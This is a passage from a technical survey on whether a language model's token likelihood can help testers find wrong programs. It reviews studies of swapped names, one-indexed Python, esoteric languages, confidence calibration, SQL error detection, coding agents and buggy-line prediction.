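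Every model gave the incorrect code a higher likelihood than the correct code in every case. The models included several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, Salesforce's CodeGen, Meta's OPT and Google's FLAN-T5. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models tended to favour the incorrect code more strongly. Size made little difference in CodeGen, and the larger of two Codex models did better.

The chat models available at the time did not provide the probabilities needed for this comparison, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both programs and asked which was correct. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but Anthropic's two Claude models chose correctly only 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%.

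The main experiment shows that likelihood can rank two programs in the wrong order. A tester who treated the less likely program in each pair as suspect would have flagged the correct one all 1,000 times. The experiment did not ask the models to write programs, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Few programmers would swap `len` and `print`, although the researchers point out that some popular libraries redefine built-in names.

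### Lists numbered from one

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had models write programs in ThonPy, a fictional language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. Real languages such as MATLAB and R also do this, so the rule itself should be familiar, though it is unusual in code that otherwise looks like Python.

The change affects only 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems. For the others, the original solution still passes its tests under the new rule. On those 53 problems, pass@1 fell by more than half for all four models.

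| Model (2023 version) | Python | ThonPy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% |
| Claude | 47.6% | 15.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 29.2% | 7.4% |

A model might fail because it did not understand the new rule. To check, Wu and colleagues asked the models to work out the result of simple ThonPy code, such as picking one item from a list. GPT-4 got 78% of these right, or 91% when told to reason step by step, so it usually applied the rule in easy cases. GPT-3.5 got only 21% right, so its low score on the full problems may be due more to misunderstanding the instruction than to difficulty writing the program.

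GPT-4 wrote a correct ThonPy program for 40.5% of the 53 problems when given one attempt, and at least one correct program for 64.9% when given ten. On some problems, then, it could write a correct program but usually did not.

The published averages imply that GPT-4's pass@1 also fell on the other 111 problems, from about 90% to 81%. The familiar answer would often have passed on those problems, so some of the additional failures probably had another cause, such as GPT-4 adjusting an index that was already right.

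Arithmetic tests by Wu and colleagues support the idea that familiarity matters, although the researchers did not measure the likelihood of the correct programs. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 82% of the time in base 8 and 23% in base 9. Base 9 is closer to base 10, but base 8 is more common, especially in computing. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% with no worked examples to 88% with sixteen.

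### Rare programming languages

Writing a program in an obscure language also requires a model to produce text that is rare in its training data. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. The models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each prompt included the language's documentation, and a program had to pass all six tests to count as correct.

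The strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. Their best result in an esoteric language was 11.2%.

| Language | How programs work | GitHub projects | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Befunge-98 | instructions on a grid, followed in several directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Whitespace | only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0% |
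| Unlambda | everything is a combination of a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | the program reads as the script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

By the same count, Python has 684,596 projects. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, in Befunge-98, when it could run its program, see the errors and revise the program up to five times. Without this help it solved 2.5% of the problems. Nearly all the successes were on the easiest quarter of the problems, which include tasks like adding two numbers.

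Giving the models three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with a 2025 workshop paper by Wang and colleagues, *In-context learning for esoteric programming languages*, in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth is based on Python, so a model can adapt what it already knows. It has much less to adapt in languages whose programs are laid out as a grid or written as a play.

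In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs broke the rules of the language and never ran. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, which the language does not allow. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs ran, and the largest problem was wrong output. GPT-5.4 typically used roughly the right method but made small mistakes, such as moving one memory cell too far.

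These scores don't isolate the effect of rarity, because the languages are also hard to program in by design. Sharma and Chopra consider the strange syntax a more important cause than the lack of training data. The project counts also don't match the scores well. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problem in it. The study did not measure the likelihood of correct programs. Doing so would need care, because correct programs are more predictable in some languages than in others.

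A more informative comparison would use a rare language that works much like a common one. ThonPy comes close because it changes only one rule, but the ThonPy results come from models released in 2023.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are further trained to work through a problem before they answer. In theory, this should help when the correct answer is unlikely, because a model that applies a cipher letter by letter can rely less on guessing a plausible sentence.

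In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than GPT-4, but the probability of the answer still affected its accuracy. In the cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. o1-preview did about as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most likely ones, but the gap in accuracy between the least and most likely sentences was no smaller than GPT-4's.

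The difference between common and rare tasks, by contrast, nearly disappeared at first with o1-preview. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words and 3% of the time from the second letters. For o1-preview, the figures were 100% and 99.9%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at a 13-place shift cipher than a 12-place one, except when the answer was a highly likely sentence.

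OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the correct answer was unlikely. OpenAI reported the number of these tokens but not their content. The model used far more of them for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost equal on both. Token counts could help a tester find cases that are harder for a model even though it still answers correctly.

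Reasoning may not remove the effect, because the model also generates its reasoning one probable token at a time. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in OLMo 2 13B, an open model with searchable training data. They prompted this ordinary language model to reason step by step, on tasks that did not involve code.

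Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 33.3% to 89.8% on formulas taken from school mathematics problems, and from 11.3% to 39.3% on less common versions of those formulas, with longer numbers, decimals or binary digits. The gap between common and uncommon versions grew from 22 points to about 50. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, since calculations with longer numbers have more chances for error.

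The pattern did not hold for capitalising book titles. When OLMo 2 reasoned step by step, it got 26.7% right for the usual format and 53.1% for an unusual one. When it answered directly, it got 87.5% right for the usual format and 47.8% for the unusual one. Probably it remembered how well-known titles look, and reasoning step by step interfered with that recall.

Li and colleagues then examined the tokens where the reasoning first went wrong. At each one, they took the 20 most probable tokens and scored how closely the model's ranking matched how often each token followed the preceding words in the training data. In one case, OLMo 2 miscounted the items in a list and wrote "appearing 5", a common phrase in that data. They calculated similar scores for links with the prompt and with earlier parts of the answer. For up to 67% of wrong tokens, depending on the task, the immediately preceding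 words had the highest of the three scores. The method compares only three possible influences and relies on correlations, so this result does not mean that familiar phrases caused 67% of the errors.

Sharma and Chopra report the newest results covered here on reasoning models and code, from tests that included o4-mini and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning settings. Reasoning did not make these models good at Whitespace or Brainfuck. But the study doesn't show whether they would still write the familiar program when a correct one differs from it only slightly. Running the swapped-name and ThonPy tests on current models would answer that much more directly.

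### Choosing tests by the likelihood of a correct solution

A tester who already has correct solutions can use them to look for hard tasks before the system writes any code. She gives the system's model each prompt, computes the likelihood of the known solution, and starts with the tasks where that likelihood is lowest.

This works best when a task has only one correct answer. If a system samples programs according to its own probabilities, its chance of passing a task with prompt $x$ is the total probability of all the programs that pass:

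$$P(\text{pass}\mid x)=\sum_{y\in C}P(y\mid x)$$

where $C$ is the set of passing programs. A coded message has one correct decoding, so the sum has one term, and a low probability for the right answer means a low chance of success. A programming task has a vast number of correct solutions, and the known one contributes only a tiny part of the sum. It may be unlikely just because its author chose odd variable names, while the system has a high chance of writing some other correct program.

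Miceli-Barone and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing two programs that differed only in the swapped names. A tester can do the same by taking the log-likelihood of a familiar but wrong program and subtracting that of the correct one:

$$\log P(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x)-\log P(y_{\text{correct}}\mid x)$$

Subtracting the correct program's likelihood from the wrong program's largely cancels the effect of odd variable names, which lower both by a similar amount. A positive difference means the model favours the wrong program. In the example of computing a median, the two programs would differ only in whether the index includes `+ 1`.

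Both scores require a reference solution, which is a serious limitation. Benchmarks and a company's old programming tasks often include one, but a new request from a user does not. Testers can sometimes create solutions automatically. Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped names in existing functions by a simple rule, so nobody had to write 1,000 answers by hand. Reasoning models are harder to score because the likelihood of a solution depends on the reasoning that comes before it.

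The likelihood of a correct solution can also differ from the likelihood of the program the system writes. If the system ignores the instruction to number lists from one, it writes `len(xs) // 2`, which is a very likely line of Python. A search for improbable programs would miss this error, but the low likelihood of the correct solution would have marked the task as risky.

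## The likelihood of a whole generated program

Searching for improbable programs misses some familiar-looking errors, but it can still be useful if the model usually assigns failing programs a lower likelihood than passing ones. Researchers check this by scoring finished programs, running the tests and comparing the results. Rathnasuriya and Yang did so in detail in October 2026 and found only a weak link between scores and test results in small open models. On the hardest of their three benchmarks, two of the four models assigned higher confidence to their failing programs than to their passing ones.

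### Three ways to score a program

Testers can score a finished program by its total log-likelihood or by the average per token, which carries the same information as perplexity. Many studies of code use a third score, the plain average of the token probabilities, and call it the model's confidence. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, define it as

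$$p_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(t_i\mid x,t_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are the tokens of the program.

A single improbable token affects the three scores differently. Suppose a line has four tokens, three with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.05. The total probability is 0.049. The average log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.47 per token, while the plain average is 0.755. Confidence measured by the plain average can therefore stay fairly high even when one token was very unlikely.

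The 2021 Codex researchers found that, among programs generated for the same task, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability worked better than choosing at random. This is easier than a tester's job because task difficulty is the same for every candidate. A tester usually has one program for each of many tasks, some much harder than others.

### How well the scores rank failures

Rathnasuriya and Yang studied the harder problem using four open code models trained to follow instructions: CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenCoder-8B. The tasks came from HumanEval+, MBPP+ (378 introductory Python problems with strengthened tests) and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems that draw on 139 software libraries).

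Each program received 17 scores. Seven use the token probabilities of the program itself, including perplexity and average entropy. Eight compare up to ten programs that the model wrote for the same prompt, and two come from asking a language model whether the program would pass. The AUROC results cover only HumanEval+ and MBPP+, because several models passed too few BigCodeBench tasks for a stable estimate.

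| Model | Benchmark | Pass@1 | AUROC of perplexity | Best AUROC of 17 scores | What the best score uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | HumanEval+ | 34.1% | 0.670 | 0.670 | token probabilities |
| DeepSeek-Coder | HumanEval+ | 70.1% | 0.623 | 0.632 | several programs |
| OpenCoder | HumanEval+ | 78.0% | 0.630 | 0.640 | token probabilities |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval+ | 71.3% | 0.617 | 0.681 | token probabilities |
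| CodeLlama | MBPP+ | 46.0% | 0.568 | 0.598 | several programs |
| DeepSeek-Coder | MBPP+ | 66.1% | 0.561 | 0.696 | several programs |
| OpenCoder | MBPP+ | 71.2% | 0.517 | 0.660 | several programs |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 65.9% | 0.622 | 0.629 | token probabilities |

Perplexity did better than guessing in all eight settings, though only barely for OpenCoder on MBPP+. No score reached 0.70. The paper also lists a second likelihood score, whose results match perplexity's to three decimal places in every setting. The two presumably rank programs identically, in which case the study does not test total likelihood separately.

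A tester could not simply adopt the best-performing score, because it differed from model to model. The score that reached an AUROC of 0.681 for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+ reached only 0.506 for CodeLlama and 0.503 for OpenCoder on the same tasks. The best figure in each row is also somewhat inflated, since it is the highest of 17 noisy measurements. OpenCoder failed only 36 HumanEval+ tasks, few enough that an AUROC can easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Asking a language model to judge the programs gave AUROCs from 0.506 to 0.631, no better than perplexity on the whole.

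The study's six prompt scores were no more dependable. Two average over the words of the prompt, and the other four use the model's probabilities for the first token after the prompt. One of these four, the entropy of that first token, had an AUROC of 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, higher than any of the 17 output scores in that setting. On MBPP+, the same score for the same model had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Most of the other prompt results were between 0.52 and 0.62.

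### Confident failures

A low AUROC can occur because token probabilities are low for all programs or because they are high for all programs. Here they were high for all programs. The table gives the average token probability of passing and failing programs.

| Model | HumanEval+ pass / fail | MBPP+ pass / fail | BigCodeBench pass / fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962 / 0.956 | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.943 / 0.956 |
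| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 / 0.943 | 0.944 / 0.938 | 0.913 / 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.956 / 0.948 | 0.924 / 0.922 | 0.936 / 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947 / 0.935 | 0.901 / 0.881 | 0.897 / 0.920 |

On the two simpler benchmarks, passing programs had slightly higher confidence scores, but the gap was never more than 0.02, and scores within each group typically varied by more than that. On BigCodeBench, failing programs had higher scores for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, and both differences were statistically significant.

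The reversal was larger among the least probable tenth of each program's tokens. For CodeLlama, those tokens had an average probability of 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones. The high overall average in failing programs was therefore not masking a few low-probability tokens.

Rathnasuriya and Yang do not explain the reversal. Some of the failures may be short or formulaic programs, which are easy to predict but never attempt the real task. Something similar may have happened with Qwen2.5-Coder. It did about as well as DeepSeek-Coder on the simpler benchmarks but passed only 8.2% of BigCodeBench tasks, compared with DeepSeek-Coder's 20.6%, and confidence varied much more among its failing programs than among its passing ones. A single repeated mistake, such as writing the answer in the wrong format, could produce both patterns, but confirming this would require reading the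 programs.

### Keeping only the confident programs

A team might use a model's confidence to decide which programs can skip careful checking. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested this by ranking each model's programs by confidence and measuring how many of the top-ranked ones passed.

On MBPP+, selecting the programs each model was most confident in worked for two of the four models. CodeLlama passed 46.0% of the tasks overall but 65.79% in its most confident tenth (25 of 38 programs). Qwen2.5-Coder passed 65.9% overall and 80.00% in its most confident quarter. DeepSeek-Coder improved only marginally. OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four, did not improve, passing 71.2% overall, 71.05% in the top tenth and 67.37% in the top quarter.

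Even the good results save little testing. A tester who skipped the quarter of programs in which Qwen2.5-Coder was most confident would check 75% of the programs (283 of 378) and find 85% of the failures (110 of 129), missing 19.

On BigCodeBench the policy would have been harmful. None of the most confident tenth of programs from CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder passed. For CodeLlama, none of the most confident quarter (285 programs) passed either, while a random selection of the same size would have contained about 19 working programs. For these two models, higher confidence was associated with failure, the opposite of what the tester expected. DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder showed modest gains on the same benchmark, so the direction of the relationship depended on the model as well as the tasks.

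### Why a likely program can be wrong

Many different programs can behave the same way, and a model divides its probability among them. Suppose a model could answer the request for a median function with five correct programs that differ only in their variable names, each with a probability of 0.12, for a total of 0.60. A single wrong program has a probability of 0.30, and other texts share the remaining 0.10. The five correct programs are together twice as likely as the wrong one, but the wrong one is the most likely single text. A system that always writes the most probable program will therefore fail. A system that picks at random according to the probabilities will pass at least 60% of the time, but when it writes the wrong program, a likelihood score will rank that program as safer than any of the five correct ones.

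Kuhn and colleagues made the same point about ordinary language in 2023, as Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, note.

Another reason is that models are trained to predict the next token of existing code. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex's probabilities were accurate for this task. When it gave a token a probability of 80%, that token was the one in the original code about 80% of the time. For whole lines, the unadjusted scores were a reasonable guide to whether the model's line would match the original exactly, but not to whether it would pass the project's tests. These two outcomes differ quite often. GPT-3.5's completions passed the tests for 33% of lines and matched the original for 24%.

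In one example from their tests of GPT-3.5, the model had to complete a function called `clear`, which takes an optional tag and removes jobs from a list. It wrote a single line that keeps every job whose tag differs from the one given. The line was wrong, although its average token probability was 91%. Among all the line completions with an average probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests.

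A model can also start from a wrong plan and implement it fluently. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a study of five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, separates a program's plan from its wording. In one experiment, Qwen3-14B received a correct plan in plain steps along with each MBPP task, and its pass@1 rose from 54% to 98%. Some improvement was inevitable because a correct plan contains much of the answer, but the size of the increase suggests that the model could usually write the code once it had a correct plan. If a model follows a wrong plan, the tokens that implement it may all be easy to predict.

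Averaging over a whole program can hide the model's uncertainty about a decisive token, and comments add more noise. *Code Is More Than Text* calculated entropy separately for code and comments. The AUROC was 0.716 for the code alone and 0.375 for the comments alone, which means that passing programs tended to have the more uncertain comments, so a score that covers the whole text combines two opposing signals.

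Across five models, the best existing method from natural-language research averaged an AUROC of 0.696. A combined score reached 0.776, but it used much more than likelihood, including the highest-entropy tokens, the agreement between several plans, and the results of running the program on tests the model had written.

Any score that treats low confidence as the sign of failure will also miss some failures. Rathnasuriya and Yang had each model write up to 50 programs for every MBPP+ task. CodeLlama never solved about 90 of the 378 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder about 57, and the other two models between 45 and 50 each. Each model solved most tasks either nearly every time or never. When a model never solves a task, it gives so little probability to all the correct programs combined that none of its attempts produces one. If the remaining probability is concentrated on one familiar wrong answer, the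 model will write that answer with confidence.

Telling the models to answer only when more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know", didn't reliably help. In the published example, OpenCoder was asked for a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, but it wrote one that checks for the sum of two squares.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A score is well calibrated if it matches the chance of passing, so that 95% of the programs scored at 0.95 pass. A program's average token probability need not be calibrated in this sense. Researchers can improve calibration by fitting a simple curve to past results and using it to convert each raw score into an estimated chance of passing. Platt scaling, the most common method, uses a logistic function with two adjustable numbers.

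The usual measure of success is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A low value can be misleading, however, because someone who knows only the overall pass rate $p$ and predicts it for every program gets a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. Spiess and colleagues therefore also report a skill score:

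$$\text{skill}=\frac{p(1-p)-\text{Brier}}{p(1-p)}$$

A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, and predicting the pass rate every time has a skill of 0. According to the paper, the German weather service regards a skill of 0.05 as the minimum for a good seasonal forecast.

Rathnasuriya and Yang's results show that a large drop in Brier score can come almost entirely from matching the average pass rate. On MBPP+, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's confidence from 0.459 to 0.248. CodeLlama passes 46% of these tasks, so giving every program a 46% chance of passing would also score 0.248 (0.46 × 0.54). The adjusted confidence reflected the pass rate and almost nothing about individual programs, and its skill was 0.001. On BigCodeBench, the Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, again with a skill of about 0.001. The highest skill in any of their settings was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder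 on MBPP+.

The older models in the 2024 study did better on some tasks. Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B, an open model from Salesforce, on writing functions, completing lines in real projects and repairing bugs. The table gives the skill of the two likelihood scores after Platt scaling.

| Task | Model | Total probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
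| Line completion | Codex | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Line completion | CodeGen2 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| HumanEval functions | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| HumanEval functions | Codex | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval functions | CodeGen2 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| MBPP functions | GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| MBPP functions | Codex | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| MBPP functions | CodeGen2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For complete functions, total probability worked better with GPT-3.5 and average probability worked better with Codex, so a tester can't tell from these results which one to use. Program length had a skill of about zero in every case, so it is unlikely that total probability worked just by measuring length. On bug repair, neither likelihood score had a skill above 0.05.

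Calibration needs past results from similar work. Spiess and colleagues found that scaling could need more than 64 programs with known outcomes to give positive skill. A curve fitted to one set of function-writing tasks carried over reasonably well to another. But when they fitted the curve for total probability on line completions and applied it to functions, the average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than always predicting the pass rate.

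Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the programs unchanged, so it cannot help a tester decide which to check first. The exception is when the relationship between confidence and correctness is reversed, as on BigCodeBench. With enough past results, the fitted curve would then slope the other way, and the tester would know to start with the programs with the highest confidence scores. She would have to establish the direction of the slope separately for each model and type of task.

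### The effect of instruction tuning

Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions, a step called instruction tuning. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+ before and after this step.

After tuning, both models were more confident in their failing programs. For OpenCoder, the average token probability of failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, and their average entropy fell by about half. Its passing programs changed by a similar amount, so the two groups remained just as hard to tell apart. The AUROC of confidence was 0.523 before tuning and 0.509 after, a difference well within the margin of error.

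DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC rose from 0.439 to 0.565 after tuning. The base model tended to give failing programs higher confidence than passing ones, and the tuned model still separated them poorly. The increase of 0.126 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.209, so it was probably not due to chance.

Testers therefore can't assume that confidence will work as well for the next version of a model as it did for the version they measured. The study covered only two model families, so it doesn't show whether tuning usually helps or hurts the ranking.

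### Confidence in database queries

Likelihood has done better at finding wrong SQL queries. *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested three systems that turn English questions into SQL, using the Spider dataset. It left out queries that failed to run, since running them already exposes the error. The probability each system assigned to its own queries separated wrong ones from right ones with AUROCs of 0.67, 0.76 and 0.79.

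SQL has fewer ways of writing the same thing than Python, which may be why likelihood follows correctness more closely in SQL. The comparison is rough, because the SQL results come from specialised systems trained on Spider, while the Python results come from general code models.

An AUROC of 0.79 still left most errors undetected. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off for each score where it classified the most queries correctly. At these cut-offs, the systems' own probabilities flagged 15% to 36% of the wrong queries. A separate model, trained on examples of right and wrong queries, flagged 37% to 68% and had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87. The researchers collected the training examples by training each SQL system on half of the databases and gathering its answers to questions about the other half.

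Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested versions of T5 and Llama 3 and a GPT-based system called DAIL-SQL on questions that differ from those the systems were built on. A simple classifier used a confidence score to determine whether to show the query to the user or withhold it. For T5 and Llama 3, the score was the entropy of the most uncertain token. They used the average log-probability of the query only for DAIL-SQL, because the full set of probabilities was not available.

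| Test questions for DAIL-SQL | Correct before filtering | Wrong queries withheld | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, some questions unanswerable | 54.2% | 79.3% | 43.7% |
| Databases not seen before | 76.5% | 98.2% | 18.8% |
| Longer queries | 66.4% | 85.4% | 2.8% |
| New query structures | 86.0% | 86.8% | 1.4% |

The percentages of correct answers are shares of all the questions. On the hospital records, the filter withheld most of the errors and about a fifth of the correct answers. On new query structures, it withheld 87% of the wrong queries but about 98% of the correct ones, so a wrong query was more likely than a correct one to reach the user. Some of this failure may come from the classifier, which can set a bad cut-off, rather than from the likelihood score itself.

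The database cannot answer some of the hospital questions. Across the systems they tested, Somov and Tutubalina found that the filter was better at catching queries written for these questions than at catching wrong queries for answerable ones. One would expect this if likelihood measures familiarity. If someone asks a hospital database about tomorrow's weather, the system has to write a query with no suitable column to use. But a query that ignores the month looks like ordinary SQL, even when the question was which patients received two drugs in the same month. A tester who uses confidence on real requests may therefore find many unanswerable questions but few of the subtle errors she was looking for.

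Among T5's errors, they found no clear relationship between confidence and the query's length or the number of tables and columns it mentioned, although they had also expected long or complicated wrong queries to get lower confidence.

### Rewriting uncertain programs

If a score identifies doubtful programs, a system could rewrite them before anyone sees them. Rakasi and colleagues tried this with three small models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, on 31 problems from HumanEval and 155 from BigCodeBench.

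Average token entropy correlated only weakly with passing on HumanEval, at −0.22 to −0.42. The system used a different signal to decide when to rewrite a program: a probe trained on the model's hidden states to predict how much several attempts would differ in behaviour. The probe's predictions correlated with passing about as weakly, at −0.20 to −0.48. When the predicted uncertainty was high, the system sampled a new program, and it repeated this up to five times until the uncertainty was low enough.

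| Model | Benchmark | Pass@1, no rewriting | Rewriting when uncertain | Rewriting until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BigCodeBench | 27.1% | 23.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench | 29.7% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | BigCodeBench | 18.1% | 23.9% | 38.1% |

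Rewriting uncertain programs lowered the pass rate in five of the six cases. The model wrote the first program by choosing the most probable token at each step, and that program was often correct even when the probe marked it as uncertain. Replacing it with a more random attempt broke more programs than it fixed. The exception was the weakest model on the harder benchmark, which had written few correct programs that rewriting could break.

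The HumanEval differences are small. One problem out of 31 is worth 3.2 percentage points, and two of the three drops are one problem each. The BigCodeBench drops are five and six problems out of 155. The evidence for harm is therefore weaker than five drops in six comparisons suggests, but there is also little sign of a benefit.

Rewriting until the tests passed helped every time. The paper does not describe a separate set of tests for grading. If the same tests decided both when to stop rewriting and whether the program counted as correct, the pass rate could hardly have fallen. Rakasi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty might still be useful for deciding which programs to test. This use is much closer to what a tester wants, but their experiment did not measure it.

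### Coding agents

A coding agent works on a task over many steps. At each step, it writes its reasoning, takes an action such as editing a file or running a command, and reads the result. Its output is a long record of reasoning and actions, so a tester has to decide how much of it to score.

*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) tested whether an agent's probabilities could predict that its next action would cause an error. The agents were built with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and their tasks were mainly bug reports from real software projects. An average record had about 65 turns and 54,000 tokens.

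| Score | AUROC on three sets of tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.57–0.59 |
| Average log-probability of the whole record | 0.65–0.67 |
| Average log-probability of the latest block | 0.68–0.70 |
| Classifier using many features of the agent's probabilities | 0.82–0.85 |

The average over the whole record did about as well as perplexity does on single programs. The classifier in the last row also used the agent's log-probabilities and did much better. The log-probabilities must therefore contain a good deal of information about coming errors that a plain average loses.

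Grotov and Malykh found that when an action failed, the agent tended to have been more uncertain than usual in the reasoning before it, but less uncertain than usual in the text of the action itself. Averaging uncertainty over both partly cancels out these differences.

The researchers' own method is for agents whose developers don't release token probabilities. A small scoring model, Qwen3-4B, computes probabilities for the agent's text, and a classifier uses separate features for the reasoning and the actions. On the 500 records from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the AUROC was 0.61 with the scoring model as released and 0.77 after the researchers trained it on records from the same agent. Merging the reasoning and actions, with a similarly trained scoring model, lowered the AUROC by about 0.05. A scoring model trained on Qwen's records also worked on those of Claude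 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model from 2024, but less well, with an AUROC of 0.69.

They then used the score to stop risky actions and make the agent plan again. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of actions that caused errors fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 49% to 44%. On a set of data-analysis tasks, errors fell from 14% to 6%, while the share solved was almost unchanged, at 64% and 63%. All these figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

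An agent's action can cause an error without the task failing, as when the agent runs a test to confirm that a bug exists. An agent can also finish without any errors and leave the bug in place. A tester deciding which of an agent's completed tasks to check first needs to know whether the likelihood of a record predicts that the finished work will fail its tests. Grotov and Malykh did not test this, and Rathnasuriya and Yang left agents out of their study.

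## Unlikely lines and tokens

A tester can use a likelihood score for a whole program to decide which program to check, but she still has to locate the fault, which may be a single operator. Scoring each line or token separately could help her find it. Software engineers first tried this on human-written code, several years before language models could write working programs.

### Bugs in human-written code

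Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, collected 8,296 bug fixes from the histories of ten open-source Java projects, including the search engine Elasticsearch and the database Derby. They counted a commit (a recorded change to a project) as a bug fix if the programmer's message describing it contained a word such as "bug", "error" or "fix". They labelled the lines the commit deleted as buggy and the lines it added as fixed. This gave them 88,058 buggy lines, 204,242 fixed lines and about 58 million unchanged ones.

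Their scoring model was an n-gram model, which estimates a token's probability by counting how often it followed the same few tokens in other code. Because code also repeats itself within a file, they added a second set of counts, called a cache, from the file that contained the line:

$$P(t\mid h)=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+H}\,P_{\text{n-gram}}(t\mid h)+\frac{H}{\gamma+H}\,P_{\text{cache}}(t\mid h)$$

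Here $h$ is the preceding tokens, $H$ is the number of times they occur in the cache, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The more often these tokens have appeared in a file, the more the model relies on that file's own patterns. The main counts came from other files in the same project. A line's score was the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which the researchers call entropy and measure in bits. One extra bit means the tokens are, on average, half as likely.

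Buggy lines were less predictable than other lines. For fixes that deleted at most two lines, the gap was 1.67 to 1.80 bits, so a typical token on a buggy line was about a third as likely as one elsewhere. When the researchers included fixes that deleted up to 30 lines, the gap shrank to 0.80 to 0.84 bits. They suggest that larger fixes also delete ordinary lines that are only indirectly related to the bug. Three projects in C and C++ showed similar gaps.

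The fixed lines were more predictable than the buggy lines they replaced, by 1.52 to 1.62 bits for the smallest fixes and 0.53 to 0.58 bits for the whole set. In one bug from the networking library Netty, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where similar code earlier in the file called `trySuccess`. Correcting the name lowered the line's score from 5.96 bits to 1.34.

Another fix had the opposite effect, raising the score by 5.75 bits. A programmer had copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line looked normal because it matched existing code.

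### Inspecting the least predictable lines first

Ray and colleagues tested whether the scores would save a reviewer time by ranking the lines and plotting the share of bugs found against the share of lines read. The area under this curve measures how quickly the reviewer finds bugs. Reading lines in random order gives a straight diagonal, so the area for the first 5% of lines is a triangle of 0.00125 (half of 0.05 × 0.05).

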